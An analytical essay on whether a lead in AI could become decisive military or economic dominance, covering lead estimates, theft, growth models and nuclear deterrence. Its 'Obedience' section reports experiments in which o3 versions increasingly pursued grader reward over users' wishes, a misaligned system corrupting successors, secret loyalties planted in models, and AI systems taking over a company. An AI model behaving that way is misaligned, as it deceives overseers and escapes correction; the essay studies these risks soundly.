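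Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson defend the explosion hypothesis against critics such as Thorstad in a paper presented as *rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish strong and weak versions of the hypothesis, and argue that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also assume that copying an AI researcher is about as good as hiring another person. A commenter objected that a laboratory staffed by copies of one researcher would have all that researcher's blind spots. In the equation, this would mean a low λ.

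On balance, the evidence from Anthropic weakens Thorstad's case, which dates from when AI did little AI research. It shows that AI can speed up that research even after people have found many of the easy ideas. But one company's results over one year can't show that each gain will produce another of the same size.

### How long a lead must last

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, with the gap between the leading project and its nearest follower. He expected that gap to be between a few months and a few years, as in earlier races for important technologies. If the takeoff lasts days and the follower is six months behind, the leader finishes before the follower begins. If it lasts decades, the follower has time to copy the leader, and several projects will probably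 go through the takeoff together. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome. Bostrom thought the takeoff was highly likely to be fast or in this middle range.

Research at twice its former pace looks more like the middle case than a takeoff in days, so the middle case deserves the most attention. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, argued that even a gradual takeoff could put one project in a position to dominate. He imagined something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. During and after the real Industrial Revolution, he reasoned, a 30-year lead in technology was probably enough to conquer a rival. With faster progress, the necessary lead should shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years, and companies often have leads of that size.

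Nobody conquered the world during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo's explanation was that spies and imitators had decades to steal from a whole economy, whereas one company could keep its AI research secret for the few years that mattered.

He later withdrew the argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had made a "big mistake" by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 36 secret ideas and its rival finds one a month, so the company is three years ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival finds ten ideas a month and catches up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 360 secret ideas. Leads in time therefore shrink when everybody speeds up, unless the leader produces most of the progress itself.

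Kokotajlo compares two projects that share nothing with each other to identical cars accelerating on a slip road three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks quickly.

The correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo replied "Maybe". The commenter's question seems to me the right one to pursue, because an army with better weapons benefits from them now, however soon its enemy will have the same.

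### What a lead in months is worth

The car comparison can be put into numbers. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, and a follower passes through the same levels as the leader *L* months later. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is then

ratio = 2^(L/d)

If the leader stays the same amount of time ahead of the follower, the ratio between them stays constant as long as the doubling time does, and grows if the doubling time shortens.

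METR provides two real doubling times for its time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) gave the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 as about seven months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the current figure at about 3.6 months. The last column of the table is hypothetical.

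| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.8 times | 128 times |
| 14 months | 4 times | 15 times | 16,384 times |

A country whose AI systems can handle tasks four times as long does not have four times the army or four times the chance of winning a war. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time before a machine breaks down. A system that never made a mistake on the test's tasks would have an infinite time horizon, but it would only have gone from, say, 99 to 100 per cent reliable at a fairly narrow range of computer work. It might still be poor at learning new skills.

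The measurements are also rough. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The table still shows how strongly the value of a lead depends on the speed of progress. With the doubling times seen so far, a lead of a few months gives an advantage of two to four times on this measure, which doesn't seem decisive. With monthly doublings, the same lead would give a much larger advantage, which could be decisive.

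### Leads so far

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single capability score. It found that American companies developed every leading model on this score from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field, nevertheless described the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 as effectively closed. It relied heavily on a public ranking in which users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranking works like chess ratings. A model 40 points ahead of another wins about 56 per cent of the votes, so users find the two almost equally good. But most people ask fairly ordinary questions, which a model several months behind may answer just as well, while a harder task would show the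 difference. A lead of 2 or 3 per cent in points also has no clear meaning because, as Ord explains, such ratings are logarithms with arbitrary constants added.

Both findings can therefore be true. The gap may well have closed for a chatbot company trying to win customers, but the first-mover argument is about research and weapons, so the lag in months on hard tasks is the better guide to it.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on its index. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap heavily, so the true lag could be noticeably shorter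 or longer.

The seven-month and four-month averages for China's lag cover different periods and different groups of models, so they don't show that the lag has shrunk. Points also don't convert neatly into months. The eight-point gap is about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. A company may use a model for its own research for months before selling access, or never sell access at all. Its real lead could then be much longer than its public one, and rivals would have less opportunity to learn from the model. But Chinese developers can hold models back too, so nobody outside the companies knows how far the true gap differs from the public one. If self-improvement does take off, the true gap will probably matter more than any published estimate.

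### Copying and theft

A follower has some advantages over a leader. It knows which approaches worked, and it can train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner, who argue that catching up is easier than pushing ahead because each further advance takes disproportionately more computing power and data, and because a follower can distil. Distillation requires only ordinary paid access to the leading model. Developers can watch for suspicious accounts, but a model that millions of people can query is hard to protect.

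Theft would transfer more than distillation, because a thief with the weights has the complete model. A rival that stole them could erase much of a company's lead overnight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and the companies could not reach four or five within a few months.

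This estimate dates from 2025. AI can help attackers break in, but it can also help defenders find flaws in their own systems. A thief also needs enough chips to run the model and enough skilled people to improve it. Stolen weights don't include the leader's unfinished experiments or its plans for the next model.

Theft also does less to close the gap when progress is fast. Suppose a rival steals the leader's newest model every three months, takes one month to put it to use and makes no progress of its own. Its lag grows from one month to four before the next stolen model comes into use. At that point, the leader is about 2.2 times as capable as the rival if capability doubles every 3.6 months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

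So copying is a strong objection to a decisive lead at the present pace of progress, but a weaker one during an intelligence explosion. A leader that expected an explosion would have strong reason to stop selling access to its best model and secure its laboratories before it began. It would lose a great deal of income, and competitors that kept selling could use theirs to buy more chips.

### From a better model to power over others

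A lead in AI does not by itself give a country control over its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest thinking of AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Believers in the race often imagine instead that one particular level gives its owner control over everybody below it. If control depends on the size of the gap, being first to any given level is worth little, and the winner must get far ahead and stay there.

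They also cite a study by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who judged from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI was unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. Armies need large numbers of weapons, and factories can't build them as fast as a computer can design them. A superintelligence might get around this, for example with a new kind of weapon or a much better strategy for using existing ones, but nobody has shown how that would work.

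Rivals would try to stop the leader. A state that expected to lose everything could sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles, and a nuclear-armed state could threaten retaliation. To succeed, the leader must either finish before its rivals understand what is happening and agree to act, or already be strong enough to withstand them. Secrecy would help it finish before they act, but rivals who suspected a secret project might strike on weaker evidence, and they could be wrong about what the project had achieved.

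### The choice to use an advantage

Bostrom gives several reasons why a human group that gained a decisive advantage might not use it. Its members may disagree, fear the consequences of a takeover or doubt that they have the advantage. They may also prefer a good outcome they are sure of to a gamble for everything, as most people would refuse to bet all they own on a coin toss to double it. A democracy would also face public opposition, at least if the public knew about the plan.

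This premise is weaker than most advocates of racing admit, but that gives rivals little comfort. They don't know who will govern the leading country in five years, and one government's restraint doesn't bind the next. Even an advantage that nobody intends to use can frighten a rival into attacking before the leading country makes any decision to use it.

### Obedience

The last premise is that the system does what the leader wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an intelligence explosion, the usual explanation of how a small lead could become decisive, also makes this premise less likely to hold. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of models to study how to make the next one safe. Ord adds that a single misaligned system that helps build its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them.

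Experiments published in July 2026 give a concrete reason for concern. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that score well. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward.

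The run included no safety training and o3 is an old model, so the experiment can't show how often a current system would disobey its owner. But it does show how a problem could stay hidden, because a model that aims to please the grader looks perfectly obedient as long as the grader and the owner want the same thing. The problem appears only when they want different things, perhaps once the system is doing work that nobody can grade. A leader in a hurry would have little time to look for such cases, and might rely on the same kind of training to move faster.

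Even a perfectly obedient system has to obey someone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which a few people could seize power with advanced AI. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone with access to the training process could give a system a secret loyalty that survived its tests and spread to the systems it helped build. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a takeover, break into computer networks and design weapons.

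Kokotajlo had something similar in mind when critics objected that no company could defeat the United States in a war. He pictured a company using AI-assisted lobbying and activism to gain control of the government from within, probably after its own AI systems had taken over the company. Small groups have often captured large institutions from within, which requires a much smaller advantage than conquering a foreign power.

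An obedient system is not obviously good for citizens of the leading country, because their country could win the race while a dozen people keep the resulting power for themselves. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for secret loyalties and give several independent bodies access to the strongest models. These measures conflict with protecting a lead, because each additional person with access to a model might leak it. But if only a dozen people can examine the model, everyone else in the country has to trust them.

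## Whether a lead could become economic dominance

A country with better AI might come to dominate the world through economic growth alone, without a war or a coup. If its economy grew fast enough for long enough, everyone else's output would become negligible compared with its own. Tom Davidson of Forethought explored this possibility in an August 2025 essay that he called speculative. He left aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

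### Faster-than-exponential growth

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays larger by the same factor. Davidson argues that AGI could change this once it automates physical as well as mental work. A country could then spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on more of them. Its growth rate would rise as its economy got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

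He illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic curve, in which Y₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

On this curve, the growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If *k* is 0.02 and the leader starts with an output of 2 and the follower with 1, the leader initially grows at 4 per cent a year and the follower at 2 per cent. The table compares this with steady growth of 3 per cent in both countries.

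| Year | Steady growth: leader and follower | Ratio | Hyperbolic growth: leader and follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.7 and 1.3 | 2 | 3.3 and 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 3.6 and 1.8 | 2 | 10 and 1.7 | 6 |
| 24 | 4.1 and 2.0 | 2 | 50 and 1.9 | 26 |

In year 25 the leader's output would be infinite, which is impossible, so growth has to slow before then. Most of the gap in the example opens in the last few years, so a leader whose growth levelled off in year 15 would be well ahead but not dominant. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything. He finds it plausible that the most advanced technology would eventually let output double in weeks.

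### Trade and copying

The example assumes that the two countries don't trade with each other. When countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got AGI at the same time and the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves, they would outgrow the United States. So a country needs more than half of world output to stop trading with the others without being outgrown by them.

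Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The American share is already about a quarter, so it can't grow eightfold, but the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's could rise from 1:3 to 8:3. The comparison is generous, because Britain must have started with less than an eighth of world output and so had more room to grow. Dominance would be easier for a bloc, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

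No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its former level. An American economy with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half of what remained, and if it doubled every year it would recover in under two years. But this assumes that every country loses the same share, and a country that lost access to ASML might well suffer more than the countries that kept it. Davidson considers a gradual separation more plausible than a sudden one.

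The objection he finds most convincing is that followers can copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. A government could try to keep new inventions secret, but buyers can take robots and phones apart, and the leader's own companies would want to sell abroad.

AGI would also be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to use German machines to build robots, which would then build more robots there. The US government could forbid companies from selling these AI services abroad, but the companies would lose much of their revenue and Chinese competitors might take their customers.

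Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the most likely candidate is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind. But if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the other 25, and partners who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together.

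### Unclaimed resources

Davidson's other argument is about resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all its rivals combined.

It isn't clear that a leader could claim more of the solar system than its share of the world economy. A country with 60 per cent of the economy might get only 60 per cent of the solar system, especially if other countries saw what was at stake. But even a proportional claim could make a temporary lead permanent. Followers would normally catch up once the leader ran out of things to invent, but if the leader had claimed 90 per cent of the available energy by then, they would still be poorer with the same technology. This argument depends on the leader already being far ahead.

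Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. Everyone else owns about US$400 trillion, so a company that started with US$1 trillion would need to double its capital nine times, to US$512 trillion. If it expected to keep its monopoly for nine months, it would have to double its factories and machines every month. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, so he would have bet against the company. He later added that an intelligence explosion in software would improve its chances.

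### The RAND model

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, the point he is least sure about. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, builds a model that includes it. He uses the title phrase for a situation in which economic feedback widens a lead faster than the follower can close it. The term describes a country's resources, not whether it wants to dominate anyone.

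The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. The technology gap, *x*, measures how much better the leader's AI systems are. The deployment gap, *z*, measures how much more its economy uses them, and the hardware gap, *h*, measures how much more infrastructure it has for running them. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The income gap, *y*, depends on these three gaps and on ordinary capital such as factories. In the simplest case, with plenty of hardware and fast investment, *y* = *x* + *z*.

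Three equations give the speed at which the gaps change:

dx/dt = φ + λx · x + β · min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ · x + λz · z − τ · max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ · y + λh · h

| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth. Below zero, copying closes the gap. Above zero, better AI helps to build better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
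| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How strongly extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

If λx is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, the gap halves in about five years. The "min" in the first equation means developers learn only from systems they have the hardware to run.

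### How a lead can grow although rivals copy

Suppose the head start is over, hardware is plentiful and copying works, so that λx and λz are both negative. Each gap would then shrink by itself, but each also feeds the other. The technology gap grows only if the ratio *z*/*x* is above |λx|/β, and the deployment gap grows only if *z*/*x* is below ρ/|λz|. A ratio that meets both conditions exists only if

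βρ > λxλz

The left side measures the strength of the loop in which wider use improves the technology and better technology widens use. The right side measures the strength of copying and catching up. If λx and λz are both −0.2, the right side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the technology leaks to the follower.

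In that second case, the gaps eventually double about every seven years. They are logarithms, so each doubling squares the underlying ratio. A leader with twice the follower's income would have four times as much after seven years, 16 times after 14 and 256 times after 21. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would level off at a very large size instead of growing without limit. The 100-fold gaps in his results therefore depend partly on the choice of equations.

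Hardware shortages change the loop. The leader's extra income pays for more chips and data centres, which let it use more AI, learn more and earn more. When investment responds quickly, this loop outruns copying if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma calls the shortage a "moat" because the richer side can overcome it faster by building more. But the condition is hard to meet. The top of μ's range corresponds to spending 10 per cent of national output on AI infrastructure. At that level, if λx and λh are both −0.2, β must exceed 0.2. At the bottom of the range, which Sytsma based on cloud spending in late 2025, β must exceed 13, far beyond his limit of 1. Unless leads fade much more slowly than this, the loop requires investment closer to wartime mobilisation than to 2025 levels.

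### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameters. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and each run simulated the gaps over 20 years. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but income gap stays below 100-fold | 100-fold income gap by year 20 |
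|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to go from equality to a 100-fold gap in 20 years. A longer head start makes such a gap more likely but barely affects how often the lead fades, which depends on the other parameters. In the fourth column's runs, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's, a much smaller lead than the label "decisive" suggests.

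Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942, or 96 per cent, had a positive λx, meaning that better AI helped to build better AI. The hardware loop accounted for 80 of the others and the loop between use and learning for two. The condition for the loop between use and learning is easy to meet within Sytsma's ranges, because βρ averages 0.25 and λxλz never exceeds 0.11, but growing deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage, and the hardware loop took over. Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with a positive λx and 14.5 years without.

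### How much the chosen ranges decide

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 per cent of runs had a positive λx, which means they assumed that technology reinforces itself. In this model, a lead always grows when λx is positive and hardware is plentiful. About 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λx reached a 100-fold gap, against about 5 per cent of the rest. If self-reinforcement were given a 10 per cent chance and the rest of the model stayed the same, a 100-fold gap would be expected in about 13 per cent of cases instead of 51 per cent. As Sytsma says, the shares in the table describe the ranges he chose and are not forecasts.

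The upper limit of 0.50 is also sensitive to its assumptions. Sytsma started with an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He assumed that automated research would make this four times as fast, adding 3 × 1.4 to the yearly rate. He also assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI and that the leader keeps a quarter of its speed-up after others copy it, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53. If the leader kept only an eighth, the limit would be about 0.26, and fewer than half of the runs would assume self-reinforcement.

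Another problem is that this calculation estimates how fast the leader pulls away, but the model multiplies that estimate by the size of the existing gap. The two rates are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When the lead is larger, the leader pulls away faster in the model than the estimate implies.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest strategy combined measures that slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware. It prevented a 100-fold gap in 92.8 per cent of cases without self-reinforcement but only 11.5 per cent of cases with it. A milder strategy, which limited where the leader could sell and use its AI, did so in 19.3 per cent and 0.8 per cent of cases, respectively.

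The contrast partly results from how the simulation is set up. Even the strongest package lowers λx by only 0.06, so a run that starts at 0.30 remains strongly self-reinforcing. The 92.8 per cent figure also comes from only about 80 runs. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, which fits the self-reinforcing cases best. In the other cases, force mattered a great deal even at a five-fold gap, where the weakest version of the same package succeeded only 30.1 per cent of the time.

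The model leaves out loss of control, war, alliances and trade in goods and services, and it assumes that AGI can replace human labour in every task. Leaving out loss of control favours the leader, since a developer might have to stop using a system it could not trust. Alliances could help either side. The hardware loop is still a reason to watch for more than an intelligence explosion, because a country without the best models could build a large economic lead if it spent enough on using the ones it had.

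### Bottlenecks

Many economists think that even very capable AI would make a country only moderately richer for a long time, because production depends on tasks that AI can't yet do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. For example, a restaurant with an infinitely fast cook can still serve meals only as fast as someone can bring them to the tables.

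They work out what would happen if machines did some tasks infinitely well while people did the rest as before. If the automated tasks account for a share *s* of national output, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes such substitution difficult. If AI did all mental work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.5, output would rise by 50 per cent, and at 0.75 it would more than triple, which is still far short of a 100-fold increase.

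The bottleneck matters less as machines take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti also simulate gradual automation that speeds up research. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Weak links delay explosive growth in this model but don't rule it out, and a delay of decades would give followers time to copy the leader.

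Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about growth to these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, an optimist, expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones imagines. Capable robots would do more to resolve the disagreement than better chatbots, since much of the work left to automate is physical.

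Weak links might also let a leading country cripple a rival's economy years before it could outgrow that rival. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to a single link can be very costly, for example if someone used AI to hack the financial system.

Firms also take time to adopt new technology. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report on whether AI will separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did, notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. It collects estimates that AI will raise output by between about 1 and 45 per cent, mostly over ten years. Even the highest estimate adds less than 4 percentage points a year to growth. But these estimates are for AI that replaces only part of human labour, so they don't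 cover the case Davidson and Sytsma have in mind. For AI that could do every human task, the report cites the economist Robin Hanson's 2001 estimate of 45 per cent growth a year.

### Who gained in 2026

So far, the country with the leading AI companies has not pulled away from other countries economically. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. That is fast for a rich country but far below the growth Davidson describes. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), written when the official estimate was still 3.4 per cent, the economist James Hamilton explains that AI investment added only modestly to American output because so much of it paid for imported goods.

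Taiwan, which makes many of those goods, is growing much faster. Its statistics agency expects growth of 13.28 per cent in 2026, the fastest since 1978, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). The agency expects growth to slow to 6.51 per cent in 2027. EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026) reports that the gains are concentrated among suppliers to the AI industry. Most Taiwanese firms may therefore see little of them.

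Taiwan's boom shows how trade can spread the gains from AI to a country that doesn't build the leading models. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after AGI, when the leading country might be able to automate chipmaking at home. Taiwan is also an American partner, so its growth strengthens the kind of bloc that Davidson thinks is most likely to outgrow its rivals.

Members of such a bloc would have to keep their best technology from outsiders. The Council of Economic Advisers describes a different American policy, which seeks "global dominance through technology exports". Exports may win the United States customers and allies, but they also give other countries the means to catch up.

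## Whether a lead could become military dominance

A country that produced most of the world's output could probably defeat any army on earth, but it might still be unable to invade North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and 7 per cent as many as the United States, and its economy is tiny compared with theirs. Before 1945, a country in North Korea's position would have needed a great power to protect it. James Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that nuclear weapons now protect it and would continue to do so against an enemy with far better AI.

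### How a poor country deters a rich one

Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling, who thought nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea could lose every battle and still destroy Seoul. This works only if some of its weapons survive whatever the enemy does first, which is why a secure second strike matters. States keep missiles in submarines, on trucks and in hardened silos so that no single kind of attack can destroy them all.

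Extra strength is of little use against a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but Fearon sees no noticeable effect on America's ability to make Kim Jong Un stop developing nuclear weapons. An invader would risk the same cities whether its economy was ten or a thousand times larger than North Korea's.

Fearon compares conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Kim presumably cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him, so he can outbid a much stronger opponent.

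To dominate a nuclear power, whoever led in AI would have to destroy its nuclear weapons before they were launched, stop nearly all of them in flight, or prevent its leaders and officers from launching them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examine much the same possibilities and say deterrence will probably survive.

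In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the danger more seriously. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still work, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it overturns the nuclear balance and controls its rivals' fate. Only the second clearly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) sees much hype in this area, especially among technologists, and cites Hendrycks and colleagues as an example.

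### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile silos are fixed, so a disarming first strike depends mainly on finding mobile weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and could pinpoint mobile launchers on land. According to the Modern War Institute, AI might detect a submarine or a missile truck by combining traces that are too faint or too numerous for human analysts to interpret.

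Edward Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) offers the most detailed case against the idea that a lead in AI could become military dominance. Geist argues that a disarming strike may require more sensor fusion, the combining of data from many sensors into one picture, than any computer can perform. Part of the difficulty is deciding which readings belong to the same object. Ten readings from one sensor can be paired with ten from another in 3,628,800 ways (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1), and each further sensor multiplies the possibilities.

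Arguments of this kind usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, so a good approximation might still locate most of the submarines. Geist's point about missing information is harder to answer, because a computer can't recover what the sensors never picked up. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) reports Geist's view that ambiguity, movement and a complicated environment will continue to let forces avoid detection.

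The side hiding its weapons can use AI too. Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines", AI systems that feed an enemy false information. The Modern War Institute describes underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine, and notes that both armies in Ukraine already use many decoys that copy the look, heat and radar signature of real equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention fog-of-war machines, but as a weapon that could help an attacker. A leader in AI would probably be better at deception than its rival, but the rival has the easier task because it only needs a few of its weapons to survive.

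If the oceans did become transparent, states could adapt. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy anti-submarine forces couldn't follow. The lakes would not hide the submarines from satellites, and a state without a large, deep lake couldn't do this. But the suggestion shows that a rival can change how it deploys its forces while the leader learns to find them.

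### The odds of a perfect strike

Suppose that a leader must destroy 200 targets and that each attack succeeds independently 99 per cent of the time. The chance that all of them succeed is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of complete success, each attack would have to succeed about 99.95 per cent of the time, which allows one failure in roughly 1,900 attacks.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In every row of the table, a single attack still has a 99 per cent chance of success.

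| Assumption | Chance that the leader achieves its aim |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent and no target may survive | 13% |
| The leader accepts up to two surviving targets | 68% |
| Each survivor fires one missile, and defences stop nine in ten | 82% |
| The leader makes two independent attacks on every target | 98% |
| All the attacks succeed or fail together | 99% |

A leader willing to accept some retaliation therefore has much better odds. But the damage from two surviving targets depends on what they are. Two trucks with one missile each could launch only two missiles, while even one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities, which might end the leader's country as a functioning state.

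Correlated failures help the leader in the last row, because the same expected number of failures is concentrated in a few disastrous attempts instead of spread over many. But they can also make repeated attacks useless, as when the leader has mistaken a decoy for a launcher. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader's map leaves out at least one real weapon, the chance of complete success with two attacks on every known target falls from 98 to about 78 per cent.

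A government would also have to know these numbers before it acted. Fearon doesn't see how AI could reliably estimate the chance of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test in the real world. By the rule of thumb used earlier for rare disasters, showing that attacks fail less than once in 1,900 attempts would take about 5,700 tests without a failure. A government could rehearse some steps, such as tracking, in peacetime, but not the whole attack against a rival trying to stop it.

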